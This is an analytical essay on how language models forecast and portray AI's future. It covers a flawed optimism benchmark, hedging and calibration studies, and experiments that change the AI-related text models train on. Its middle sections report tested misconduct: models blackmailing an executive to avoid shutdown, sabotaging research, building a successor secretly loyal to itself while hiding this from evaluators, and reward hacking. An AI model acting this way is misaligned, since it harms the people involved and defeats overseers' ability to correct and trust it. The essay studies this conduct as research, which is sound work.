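Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each about everyday life, academic study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. None concerns the future of AI. In one, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes the exam and, in a separate request, the probability that the student doesn't. The score for each pair of answers, in percentage points, is:

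score = success − (100 − failure)

GPT-5.4 once gave this student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the score is 72 − 80 = −8. A consistent model would score 0. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

Sixteen models from eight developers answered every question at least five times, and fourteen had positive average scores. The highest was +16.6, for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. Llama 3.3-70B scored +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0 and Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2. The only two models below zero were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. In a control test, the scenarios stated the probability outright, such as an admission rate of 25%, and the models repeated it. The mismatch appeared only when they had to judge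 a probability themselves.

### Why a positive score may not mean optimism

The formula is the same as success + failure − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model that gives success 70% and failure 45% scores +15, and so does one that gives success 45% and failure 70%, even though its answers make failure more likely. The paper's abstract gives the example of a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Those answers score −15, which counts as pessimism, although they make success more than four times as likely as failure.

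A little algebra shows what the score leaves out. Suppose the true chance of success is p. A model adds o points of optimism to success and takes them from failure, and it also adds c points to whichever outcome the question names:

success = p + o + c

failure = (100 − p) − o + c

score = 2c

The score misses optimism that raises the probability of success and lowers the probability of failure by the same amount, because the two changes cancel out. A model that gave every struggling startup a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score a perfect 0. The score would detect optimism that raised only the answers about success, but it can't distinguish this from overclaiming, which is giving too much probability to whatever the question mentions.

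Cho and Koshiyama report separate averages for six models, from a pilot with five runs. The last column below is the difference between those averages:

| Model | Score | Average for success | Average for failure | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | 57.3% | 55.8% | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +9.7 | 54.2% | 55.5% | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | 49.8% | 56.4% | −6.6 |
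| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.0 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +3.8 | 48.1% | 55.6% | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −5.5 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success. Gemini Pro 3.1's estimates favoured failure even more than those of Sonnet, the "pessimistic" model. The last column is a fairer way to compare the models because all six judged the same scenarios, but it doesn't show whether any of them is too optimistic, since nobody knows how often these imaginary students and shopkeepers would succeed. Cho and Koshiyama call Sonnet's failure estimates nearly accurate because they are close to 50%, but there is no reason to treat 50% as the correct answer. They do acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's positive score comes from inflating both answers.

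The probabilities that models give for an outcome and its opposite often don't add up to 100%, and the size of the error depends much more on the model than on the subject area. If this also happens in forecasts about AI, the same model could give inflated numbers both to a user who asks how likely AI is to go badly and to one who asks how likely it is to go well.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no", which is evidence against attributing the overclaiming to a general tendency to answer "yes". Five models classified legal texts, first by choosing between two labels and then by answering yes or no. In English, the yes/no format increased answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%. Four of the five models leaned towards "no" even when asked whether they disagreed. Llama 3.3-70B said "no" more often in the plain yes/no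 format, yet it had one of the highest scores in *OptimismBench*. The direction of the bias may also depend on the model, since *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

### Opposite effects of tuning

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with the chat models built from them:

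| Model | Base score | Chat score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
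| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Tuning lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's developer rewarded truthful answers more heavily and Llama's rewarded helpful ones. Tuning did not reliably make the answers more consistent, as the score moved closer to zero in five pairs and further away in six.

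Some of the base scores are weak evidence. The two largest Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%. Llama-3.2-1B's two answers added up to about 66% on average, which may mean such a small model hardly understood the task. Without separate averages for success and failure, the comparison also can't show that tuning made any of these models more hopeful.

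### Warnings, languages and other tasks

To see whether a model could correct itself, Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, and they conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But this drop of about 3.5 points is in the average estimate, while the bias score is the sum of two estimates. If the average covers both questions equally, the score would fall by about 7 points, which is most of GPT-5.4's +10. The warning also doesn't suit the score, because a model that followed it perfectly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure by the same amount, leaving the score unchanged.

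The language of the question mattered much less than the choice of model. Seventeen models answered in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and none scored positive in one language and negative in another. The standard deviation was 7.2 points between models and 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Some models varied more, such as Mistral Small, which scored +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese.

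The type of question had a much larger effect. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, all seven had positive scores when they rated the importance of opportunities and risks. Six had negative scores, from about −13 to −70, when they rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Llama 3.3-70B had the lowest score, and at −70 the two ratings add up to only 30 out of 200. Any rating below 50 is advice against, so the model was on average advising against both acting and not acting, which looks more like hedging than pessimism.

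### Tilt in forecasts about people and science

An older experiment, *The Futures Too Bright* (Liu and Kirshner, 2024), gives more direct evidence of optimism. It found that GPT-4 was overly positive when it forecast how individual people would fare. The bias shrank when the data and task were the same but the outcome was not about a person. Liu and Kirshner attribute the bias partly to GPT-4's ability to turn descriptive details into a positive story. If newer models share this bias, they could be more optimistic about a named researcher at an AI company than about the industry, but nobody has tested this on AI scenarios.

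*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on forecasting questions built from 4,760 scientific advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026. Six models scored 45% to 53%, close to chance, on whether an advance would happen, but they were much better at choosing the method that would make it possible. All six dated advances too late on average, from 5 months for Llama 3.3 to 36 months for GPT-4o. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that was published in December 2025.

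Part of this lateness comes from how the test works. A collection that ends in 2026 can't include an advance that takes until 2035, so even a sensible forecaster would guess too late more often than too early. Old forecasts in the training text could also make a model's predictions too late. A model that expects science to move slowly would probably also date the milestones too late when writing a history of AI. That history might seem cautious or reassuring, even though the model has only misjudged the pace.

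### Do models pull forecasts towards 50%?

*OptimismBench* is poorly suited to measuring hedging because its prompt discourages hedging and its main scores leave out answers of exactly 50%. Such answers made up 2% to 30% of the total, depending on the model. Forecasts on questions that have since been settled provide better evidence.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, report that models hedge towards 50%, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right. They think the habit probably comes from reinforcement learning on human preferences. To correct it, they push each forecast p away from the middle:

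corrected forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = √3

This correction raises 60% to 67% and 90% to 98%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Alur and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (lower is better).

The correction was applied to averages of ten forecasts, and averaging already removes extreme answers, so the improvement doesn't prove that each forecast was too cautious. The same correction also helps people, though the AI system seems to have needed a stronger one. The best value of a was 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for human superforecasters, who have exceptional records.

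Newer results give less support to the idea that models always hedge. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same kind of correction to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and its Brier score got 1.68% worse. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 avoided extreme probabilities even when betting markets implied that an event was nearly certain, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the markets.

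The wording of a prompt can change whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were usually overconfident, but that a narrative prompt led two Claude Sonnet models to assign a 50% probability to events that happened 80% of the time. Narrative prompts therefore do not reliably reduce hedging, although Pham and Cunningham had found that stories made GPT-4 more accurate on some questions.

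Hedging can also make a forecast more alarming, because moving the estimate for an unlikely event towards 50% raises it. The correction above would lower a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe to 2.2%, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show whether the original estimate was hedged.

Making forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model with no special training to reconcile related forecasts, it removed every inconsistency they measured but worsened the Brier score by 3.98%. A model they trained to examine the reasoning behind the forecasts improved the score by 9.3% but left some inconsistencies.

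### Calibration before and after tuning

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that calibration is a property of many forecasts together, and that about 30% of such events should not happen. A single surprise is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster's calibration.

Most comparisons of base and tuned models measure calibration on questions with known answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that these comparisons suggest tuning worsens calibration, even when it improves accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested one Mistral model at different stages of training. The base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through preference training (DPO).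 Unlike text prediction, DPO does not reward accurate probabilities. DPO also reduced the variety of stories in the OLMo models more than any other stage did.

The chat format may also play a part. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers tested tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from the effect of tuning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to paraphrasing than its base version, which is another reason to word questions about AI risk in more than one way.

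Much of this evidence points to overconfidence rather than hedging. One possible reason is that many tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Forecasting systems can use different incentives. *AlphaBet* (2026) reproduces instructions that include the warning "both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you." This is true under the Brier score, where lower is better. If an event has an 85% chance of happening, a forecast of 85% has an expected score of 0.1275, while a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.19.

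### Cautious words and balanced paragraphs

A model can also hedge in words, by using "might" and "perhaps" or by following every benefit with a risk. The evidence does not show that models always do this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier work in which models used little hedging language because they favoured helpful, decisive answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedging was still a poor guide to which answers to trust.

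Researchers measuring balance in writing about AI should count it separately from doubt. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) puts words such as "might" and "perhaps" in one group and "however" and "on the other hand" in another. A forecast can contain many words from the second group and still give a clear probability. Word counts also don't show whether a qualification actually limits a claim. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives no credit for "empty filler with no real limit on certainty", and the one in *Jagged Judges* (2026) reserves its highest hedging score for answers so balanced that their position is hard to find.

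To test fairly whether models write balanced forecasts by default, researchers would have to ask only what is likely to happen, whereas Engadget's editors asked for both good and bad outcomes. Researchers would also have to account for any instructions on tone from the developer.

### Warranted uncertainty and evasion

Alur and colleagues present two forecasts by OpenAI's o3 model as examples of hedging, but only the second is convincing. In the first, the model gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month. That seems reasonable, since the index had risen in about 61% of past months. The index did rise, but that doesn't mean 60% was too low.

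The second forecast was about whether César Cielo's world record for the 50-metre freestyle would last another month. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model put the chance of its being broken in any given week at about 0.13%. The Paris Olympics were about to begin, which justified a higher figure. But the model then cut the record's chance of surviving from 98% to 97% "to hedge" against unknowns, without estimating how likely they were. That raised the implied chance of a new record by half, from 2% to 3%.

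The same distinction applies to written forecasts about AI. Suppose the question is whether AI systems will do most of the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2030. One answer might be, "About 50%. If they can run month-long projects without help by the end of 2028, I would say 75%, and if they can't, 25%." Another might be, "This is possible, but significant challenges remain, and much will depend on technical, economic and regulatory factors."

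The first answer isn't evasive, even though it gives the least committal number available. It specifies what evidence would change the forecast, and its numbers can be checked against each other, since together they imply a 50% chance that the systems can run such projects by the end of 2028. No event could prove the second answer wrong, and it would fit the question equally well if the date were 2028 or 2050. Changing the date is therefore a simple way to test whether a model is making a forecast.

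## Experiments that change what a model reads about AI

Surveys and story counts describe what trained models write, but they can't show how much of it comes from what people have written about AI. To find that out, researchers have to change the training text and retrain the model. Two teams published such experiments in 2026. Both measured how their models behaved, and neither had them write about AI's future.

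Both teams were interested in a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. According to the hypothesis, a model trained on many accounts of AIs acting against their developers' intentions learns to predict that AIs will behave that way, and then behaves that way itself because a chat model answers in the character of an AI. If the hypothesis is right, writing about dangerous AI could make AI slightly more dangerous. Tice and colleagues take the name from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

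### Four models and four collections of text

Tice and colleagues compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from another 50 billion in midtraining, a late part of pretraining with longer and better documents. The first model's training text kept its ordinary documents about AI. For the second, the researchers removed every document their blocklist flagged and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For the third and fourth, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a dangerous choice. The AIs choose badly in the third model's synthetic documents and well in the fourth's.

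Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, film summaries and passages of science fiction. Each document was based on one of 2,671 test questions, with thousands per question, so the models trained on them had seen material tailored to the test. The researchers therefore set aside another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, and had no documents written for them.

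Every question offers one acceptable action and one misaligned action. In one question inspired by "AI 2027", an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The researchers told each model that it was an AI, and the prompt for the chat models also described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They asked each question in eight formats, half with the options in reverse order. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

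| Text about AI | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | Chat model | Chat model, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

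Good examples had a large effect, and the fall from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the held-out questions were still similar to the other questions, since both sets came from writing on AI safety.

The other base-model results are harder to interpret. A model that guesses between two options will choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The unfiltered model's 45% and the 51% are both close to that, so they may reflect poor understanding of the questions as much as an expectation that AIs misbehave. Filtering did lower the rate, but the blocklist caught many kinds of text about AI, so the result can't show whether novels, safety papers or news reports made the difference.

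### Bad examples that seemed to help

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards, the model that had learned from bad examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model and 28% for the filtered one. This is surprising, because a model trained on bad examples would be expected to do worst.

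Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about bad behaviour represents that behaviour more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. That may be right, but they did not test it. The model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the share of bad examples in its text stayed the same. The researchers could not explain this drop, which suggests that something else may be involved. They trained only one model per condition because of the cost, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

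The timing of the synthetic text mattered more than its quantity. For the models in the last two rows of the table, the researchers took the finished unfiltered base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These models saw less than a tenth as much synthetic text as models that got it throughout training, yet their base versions changed far more. The bad examples still had a harmful effect after post-training, when the rate was 43%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

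This weakens the experiment as evidence about existing science fiction. Novels and film scripts are scattered through a pretraining collection, as the bad examples were in the third row. There, the examples had no effect on the base model's held-out answers, and the chat model did better than the unfiltered one. The clearest harm came from concentrating bad examples at the end, which no developer would do by accident.

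Two existing open models of about the same size also did well without any of these documents. With the same prompt, OLMo-2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time and OLMo-3 7B 13% of the time. They differ from the experimental models in many other ways, but their results show that a model doesn't need special text about AI to score about as well as the one trained on good examples.

### Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs

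Anthropic's experiments began with a failure in its own products. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes used blackmail in a fictional scenario. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a version in which an AI that monitors a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair.

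Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from other parts of the training, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on its pretraining prior. They favour the last. The safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model has tools and acts on its own. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

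In a related test, where the AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though it still misbehaved quite often as "Claude". Safety training seems to have improved the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of how an AI behaves.

To change that general idea, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction and then on ordinary chat transcripts. They generated the fiction by prompting a base model with Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, followed by an introduction to stories "describing superintelligent AI". The stories were not designed around blackmail or the other situations in the tests, but the model trained on them misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them.

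A larger collection combined such stories with documents about the constitution, many written like online blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories in which characters show good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The narration in these stories describes the characters' thoughts and feelings, so the model learns from the reasons for an action as well as the action. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether describing these thoughts and feelings matters, or whether any stories about kind AIs would be enough.

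Tice and colleagues found that fiction reduced misalignment far less than the documents based on test questions. They rewrote out-of-copyright books to include a friendly AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion, and added these books to midtraining. They suggest that too much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or that small models can't apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes choice. Anthropic's models are more capable and its stories focus more on the AI's reasoning, so the two results may be compatible. Nobody has compared the two sets of stories on the same model.

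### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Kutasov and colleagues showed that adding stories and documents about well-behaved AIs reduces misconduct. They write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they did not remove science fiction from any model's training text, so their results don't show that it caused the misconduct.

News coverage often dropped the qualification. The Next Web's headline presents the cause as something Claude "learned" from stories, though it attributes the claim to Anthropic. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes a broader statement from the company, which blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text would include safety research and newspaper articles as well as novels.

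The success of a treatment for misconduct is not enough to establish the cause. Kutasov and colleagues found another treatment that worked even better. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The average rate of misconduct across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%, although these conversations contain no stories about admirable AIs. If the researchers had tried only this method, they might have attributed the misconduct to a lack of practice in ethical reasoning rather than to science fiction.

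Models may also learn harmful behavior from fiction about people. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after someone insults them. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Blackmail is common in thrillers about people, so a model could have learned it without any stories about AI.

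The same research found that a model picks up behaviour more readily from characters who resemble the assistant, such as helpful ones, than from dismissive ones. If this also applies to AI characters, the courteous and competent HAL may have influenced chat models more than the Terminator, who is much less like an assistant. This is speculation, but researchers could test it with stories about two machines that do the same harm but differ in how they treat people in conversation.

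The scenario itself may also have encouraged the model to treat it as fiction. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people". A scenario with an affair, a secret and a deadline resembles a thriller, whatever the model has learned about AI. The misconduct is still a concern because a real situation could have the same elements, but the blackmail rate is weak evidence of how often a model would misbehave in a more ordinary workplace.

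Futurism's *Blame Game* objects that Anthropic is shifting responsibility to the internet, and that AI companies benefit from describing threats they can then offer to solve. Anthropic does have an interest in the explanation, and it tested its own models with its own methods. But the criticism overlooks Kutasov and colleagues' claim that the stories mattered because Anthropic's safety training did not cover situations in which the model acts on its own. By that account, the company was partly responsible.

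Ed Finn accepts the explanation in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), and compares training a model on killer-robot stories to telling toddlers about every bad decision in human history with only an occasional happy tale. Finn calls the material that feeds a person's or a model's imagination its "imagination diet", and argues that removing bad examples is not enough because models also need stories about robots that behave well. The results of Tice and colleagues support the case for adding good examples, which worked much better than filtering. Their experiments with fiction give less support to the idea that those examples should be stories.

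The evidence doesn't settle whether Claude behaves like the AIs in the stories it has learned from, though Finn treats it as settled. Finn also says the stories had a much stronger effect than Anthropic's document training, but Anthropic used the same training method for both and got its best results from a mixture.

### How easily other training overrides the lesson

The evidence is mixed on whether the effect of what a model reads about AI survives the rest of its training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an imaginary world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter with egalitarian rules, even when a cheaper crew is available. They then trained it on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two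 later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the process but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the cheaper crew won instead of the one the charter prescribed. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still stated the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before.

Other developers and researchers also found limits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the work of Tice and colleagues. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, and brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Models that learn to reward hack, or exploit flaws in a task to get a high score, can start to misbehave more generally. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this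 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but the wider misbehaviour still occurred.

Kutasov and colleagues, in contrast, report that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that their training tasks were designed to make the model harmless, as the documents were. Another Anthropic experiment fits this explanation. Training on documents about a model's intended values, followed by example conversations, reduced misconduct more than the conversations alone, whether there were 1,250 conversations or 80,000. Documents seem to work best when later training encourages the same behavior. Commercial training also rewards finishing tasks, winning users' approval and passing tests, which may not always encourage the behavior the documents describe.

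### Would the same training brighten a model's futures?

These experiments are about how an AI behaves, but the added text portrays AI, so it could easily change how a model portrays AI too. A model trained on thousands of stories about well-behaved superintelligent machines has more material for writing another. Such stories could also supply the detail that hopeful futures in human writing often lack. If someone then asked for a history of AI from 2027 to 2040, a hopeful one might be easier for the model to write.

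Some of Anthropic's documents are meant not only to improve Claude's behaviour but also to teach it "a more positive prior about how the world operates", according to a prompt that Kutasov and colleagues used to revise documents. A model with a more positive view of the world might write more cheerfully about pandemics and elections as well as AI. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

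There are good reasons to expect a smaller change, or none. A chat model plays one AI character, but a history of AI includes many, built by rival companies and governments. The name effect suggests that training can improve the character called Claude while leaving other AIs in the model's writing much as they were. Such a model might behave well as Claude but still portray Agent-4 as treacherous. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, so a model may not consistently apply even what it has learned about Claude.

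Stories about good AIs still include danger. In the documents by Tice and colleagues, the AI often considers the harmful option before rejecting it. A model trained on them might write more stories about near-disasters, in which a machine could have seized power but chose not to. These stories would end more happily but contain just as much threat. A scenario can also turn out badly even if every AI in it follows its developers' wishes, because a war or a person misusing AI can still cause a catastrophe.

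The effects may be too narrow to change the fiction and forecasts that models write. When Tice and colleagues gave their base models a standard personality test, the good examples made little difference to traits such as extraversion and openness. Probability estimates may be even harder to change. If models get their estimate of about 10% for an AI catastrophe from published surveys, stories about kind machines won't necessarily change it, because the surveys are still in the training text.

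### Good conduct and accurate accounts of danger

If such training does make a model write more optimistically about AI, developers will face a conflict between making the model behave well and making it portray AI accurately. Suppose a company plans to run 1,000 AI agents, 50 of which will exceed their permissions in the first year, and asks a model to predict that number. A model that has learned mostly from stories about trustworthy AIs might be trustworthy itself and still answer 10, and the company would then hire too few people to monitor the agents.

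Anthropic's instructions for its synthetic documents call for a range of tones and allow criticism of the constitution, but they rule out quoting a real AI model that behaves badly, in case Claude learns that this is how it behaves. This rule makes sense for shaping Claude's conduct, but it makes the documents a biased sample of how AIs actually behave.

True reports of AI misbehavior are the hardest case. Anthropic's 2025 account of the blackmail describes real test results, and later models will probably be trained on it and on the news coverage. If the self-fulfilling hypothesis is correct, such reports could make future models slightly more likely to blackmail people. Removing the reports from the training data would make those models less useful for warning people about AI blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by using models whose pretraining ended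 before the report came out, but that won't be possible with new models.

The conflict may be mild in practice. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, a base model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time when the ordinary text about AI was kept and 4% when it was filtered out. After post-training, the figures were 9% and 7%. A developer could therefore keep the novels, warnings and incident reports, add good examples, and lose little of the benefit. It might also help to separate facts from values, as in a document that reports that AI systems have blackmailed people in tests and then explains why an assistant should not. People can learn about crime without becoming criminals, and there is no obvious reason why a model could not learn about AI misbehavior without adopting it.

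### An experiment on portrayal

A direct test would measure conduct and portrayal in the same models. Researchers could start with several copies of one base model and give each a different set of extra documents of equal length:

- stories about AIs that behave well
- stories about AIs that behave badly
- stories about people who behave well
- ordinary text with no connection to AI or ethics

The human stories would show whether the stories have to be about AI, and the ordinary text would control for the effect of extra training, which the comparison model in Anthropic's first story experiment did not receive. All the copies would then go through the same post-training. The researchers would test each copy before and after, since Tice and colleagues found that post-training could reverse the order of the results.

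Each copy would answer questions about its own conduct, write many histories of the period from 2027 to 2040, and estimate the probability of several outcomes. Some histories should feature the assistant by name, some should feature an AI from an invented company, and others should be unrelated to AI, such as histories of a future epidemic. If training on the good-AI stories makes only the histories about the assistant more positive, it has changed one character. If all the AI histories become more positive, it has changed the model's picture of AI. If the epidemics also end better, it has made the model more optimistic in general.

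Detecting a fall in catastrophic endings from 40% to 30% would take about 360 histories from each version of the model, by the usual statistical standards. The researchers should also train each version several times, because differences between training runs could otherwise look like effects of the stories.

Researchers could test how accurate a model's view of AI is, as well as how optimistic, by asking it to predict the results of AI safety tests that came out after its training text ended. A model that predicts less misconduct than those tests found has become too optimistic about AI, even if it behaves well itself. A rough version of the experiment would be easy to run because Tice and colleagues have released their models. Researchers could give each model the same opening lines of a history of AI and count how the continuations end, although models this small may not write coherent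 histories.

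## Developers' rules, refusals and softened catastrophes

Anthropic's constitution mainly sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, though Anthropic also used it to generate training stories about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI publishes a similar document for its models. Both documents cover fiction, disputed subjects, dangerous information and tone, so they apply when someone asks a chat model for a story in which AI destroys humanity. They describe the companies' intentions, so tests are needed to find out what the models write.

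### OpenAI's rules on fiction and forecasts

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long set of instructions to the company's models, with examples of good and bad answers. Each instruction has a level of authority. Users, and the outside developers who build products on the models, cannot override root-level or system-level rules. The rest are defaults. A user has to override a user-level default explicitly, while a guideline gives way even to hints in the context. These passages from the version of 27 October 2025 bear on writing about AI's future:

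| Subject | Level | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | User | Present the significant views fairly, except in role-play and creative work |
| One-sided argument | User | Generally argue for any position a user requests |
| Optimism | User | Be generally hopeful, without a cheerful spin |
| Creativity | Guideline | Take some risks instead of always choosing the most predictable option |
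| Uncertainty | Guideline | Express doubt in ordinary words, and give percentages only on request |
| Gore | System | Avoid extreme gore unless the context, such as art, makes it appropriate |
| Dangerous information | Root | Give no detailed, actionable steps for causing harm |

These rules broadly allow fiction about an AI takeover. OpenAI tells the model to help with creative work "without attempting to impose an objective point of view", so the model should not insist on adding a paragraph about the benefits of AI to a novel in which machines kill everyone. The model may also invent facts. In one example, a user requests fake government statistics for a satirical article, and OpenAI approves of an answer that makes some up, since the user doesn't expect them to be true. The same reasoning would let the model invent a death toll for a novel.

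A user can also request a one-sided essay arguing that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI includes a request for a critique of itself among its examples and marks a refusal as a violation. But when a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the answer OpenAI approves begins by mentioning that his regime killed millions. So OpenAI tolerates some caveats in one-sided writing, at least on subjects like Stalin.

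Forecasts are different because the objectivity rule applies to them by default. The model should give the strongest arguments for each position, and give each one space according to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is. Field found that experts disagree about AI risk, so a model that followed this rule would write a balanced forecast even if it had no bias of its own.

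The rule on uncertainty has a similar effect. OpenAI lists predictions about the future among the reasons to express doubt, and recommends phrases such as "I think" and "It might be". If ChatGPT forecasts that AI "might" cause a catastrophe and gives no probability, it could be following this rule. But OpenAI also discourages excessive hedging, and ranks confident right answers above hedged right ones and confident wrong answers last. That ranking offers little help with a history of AI running to 2040, because nobody yet knows which answers are right.

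### The argument over optimism

The passage on optimism has attracted the most criticism. It describes an assistant that takes inspiration from how "progress and technology have consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth" and tries to continue this momentum. According to Vauhini Vara's Atlantic article *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism*, OpenAI quietly added this description in September 2025, and it seems to conflict with the rule on objectivity.

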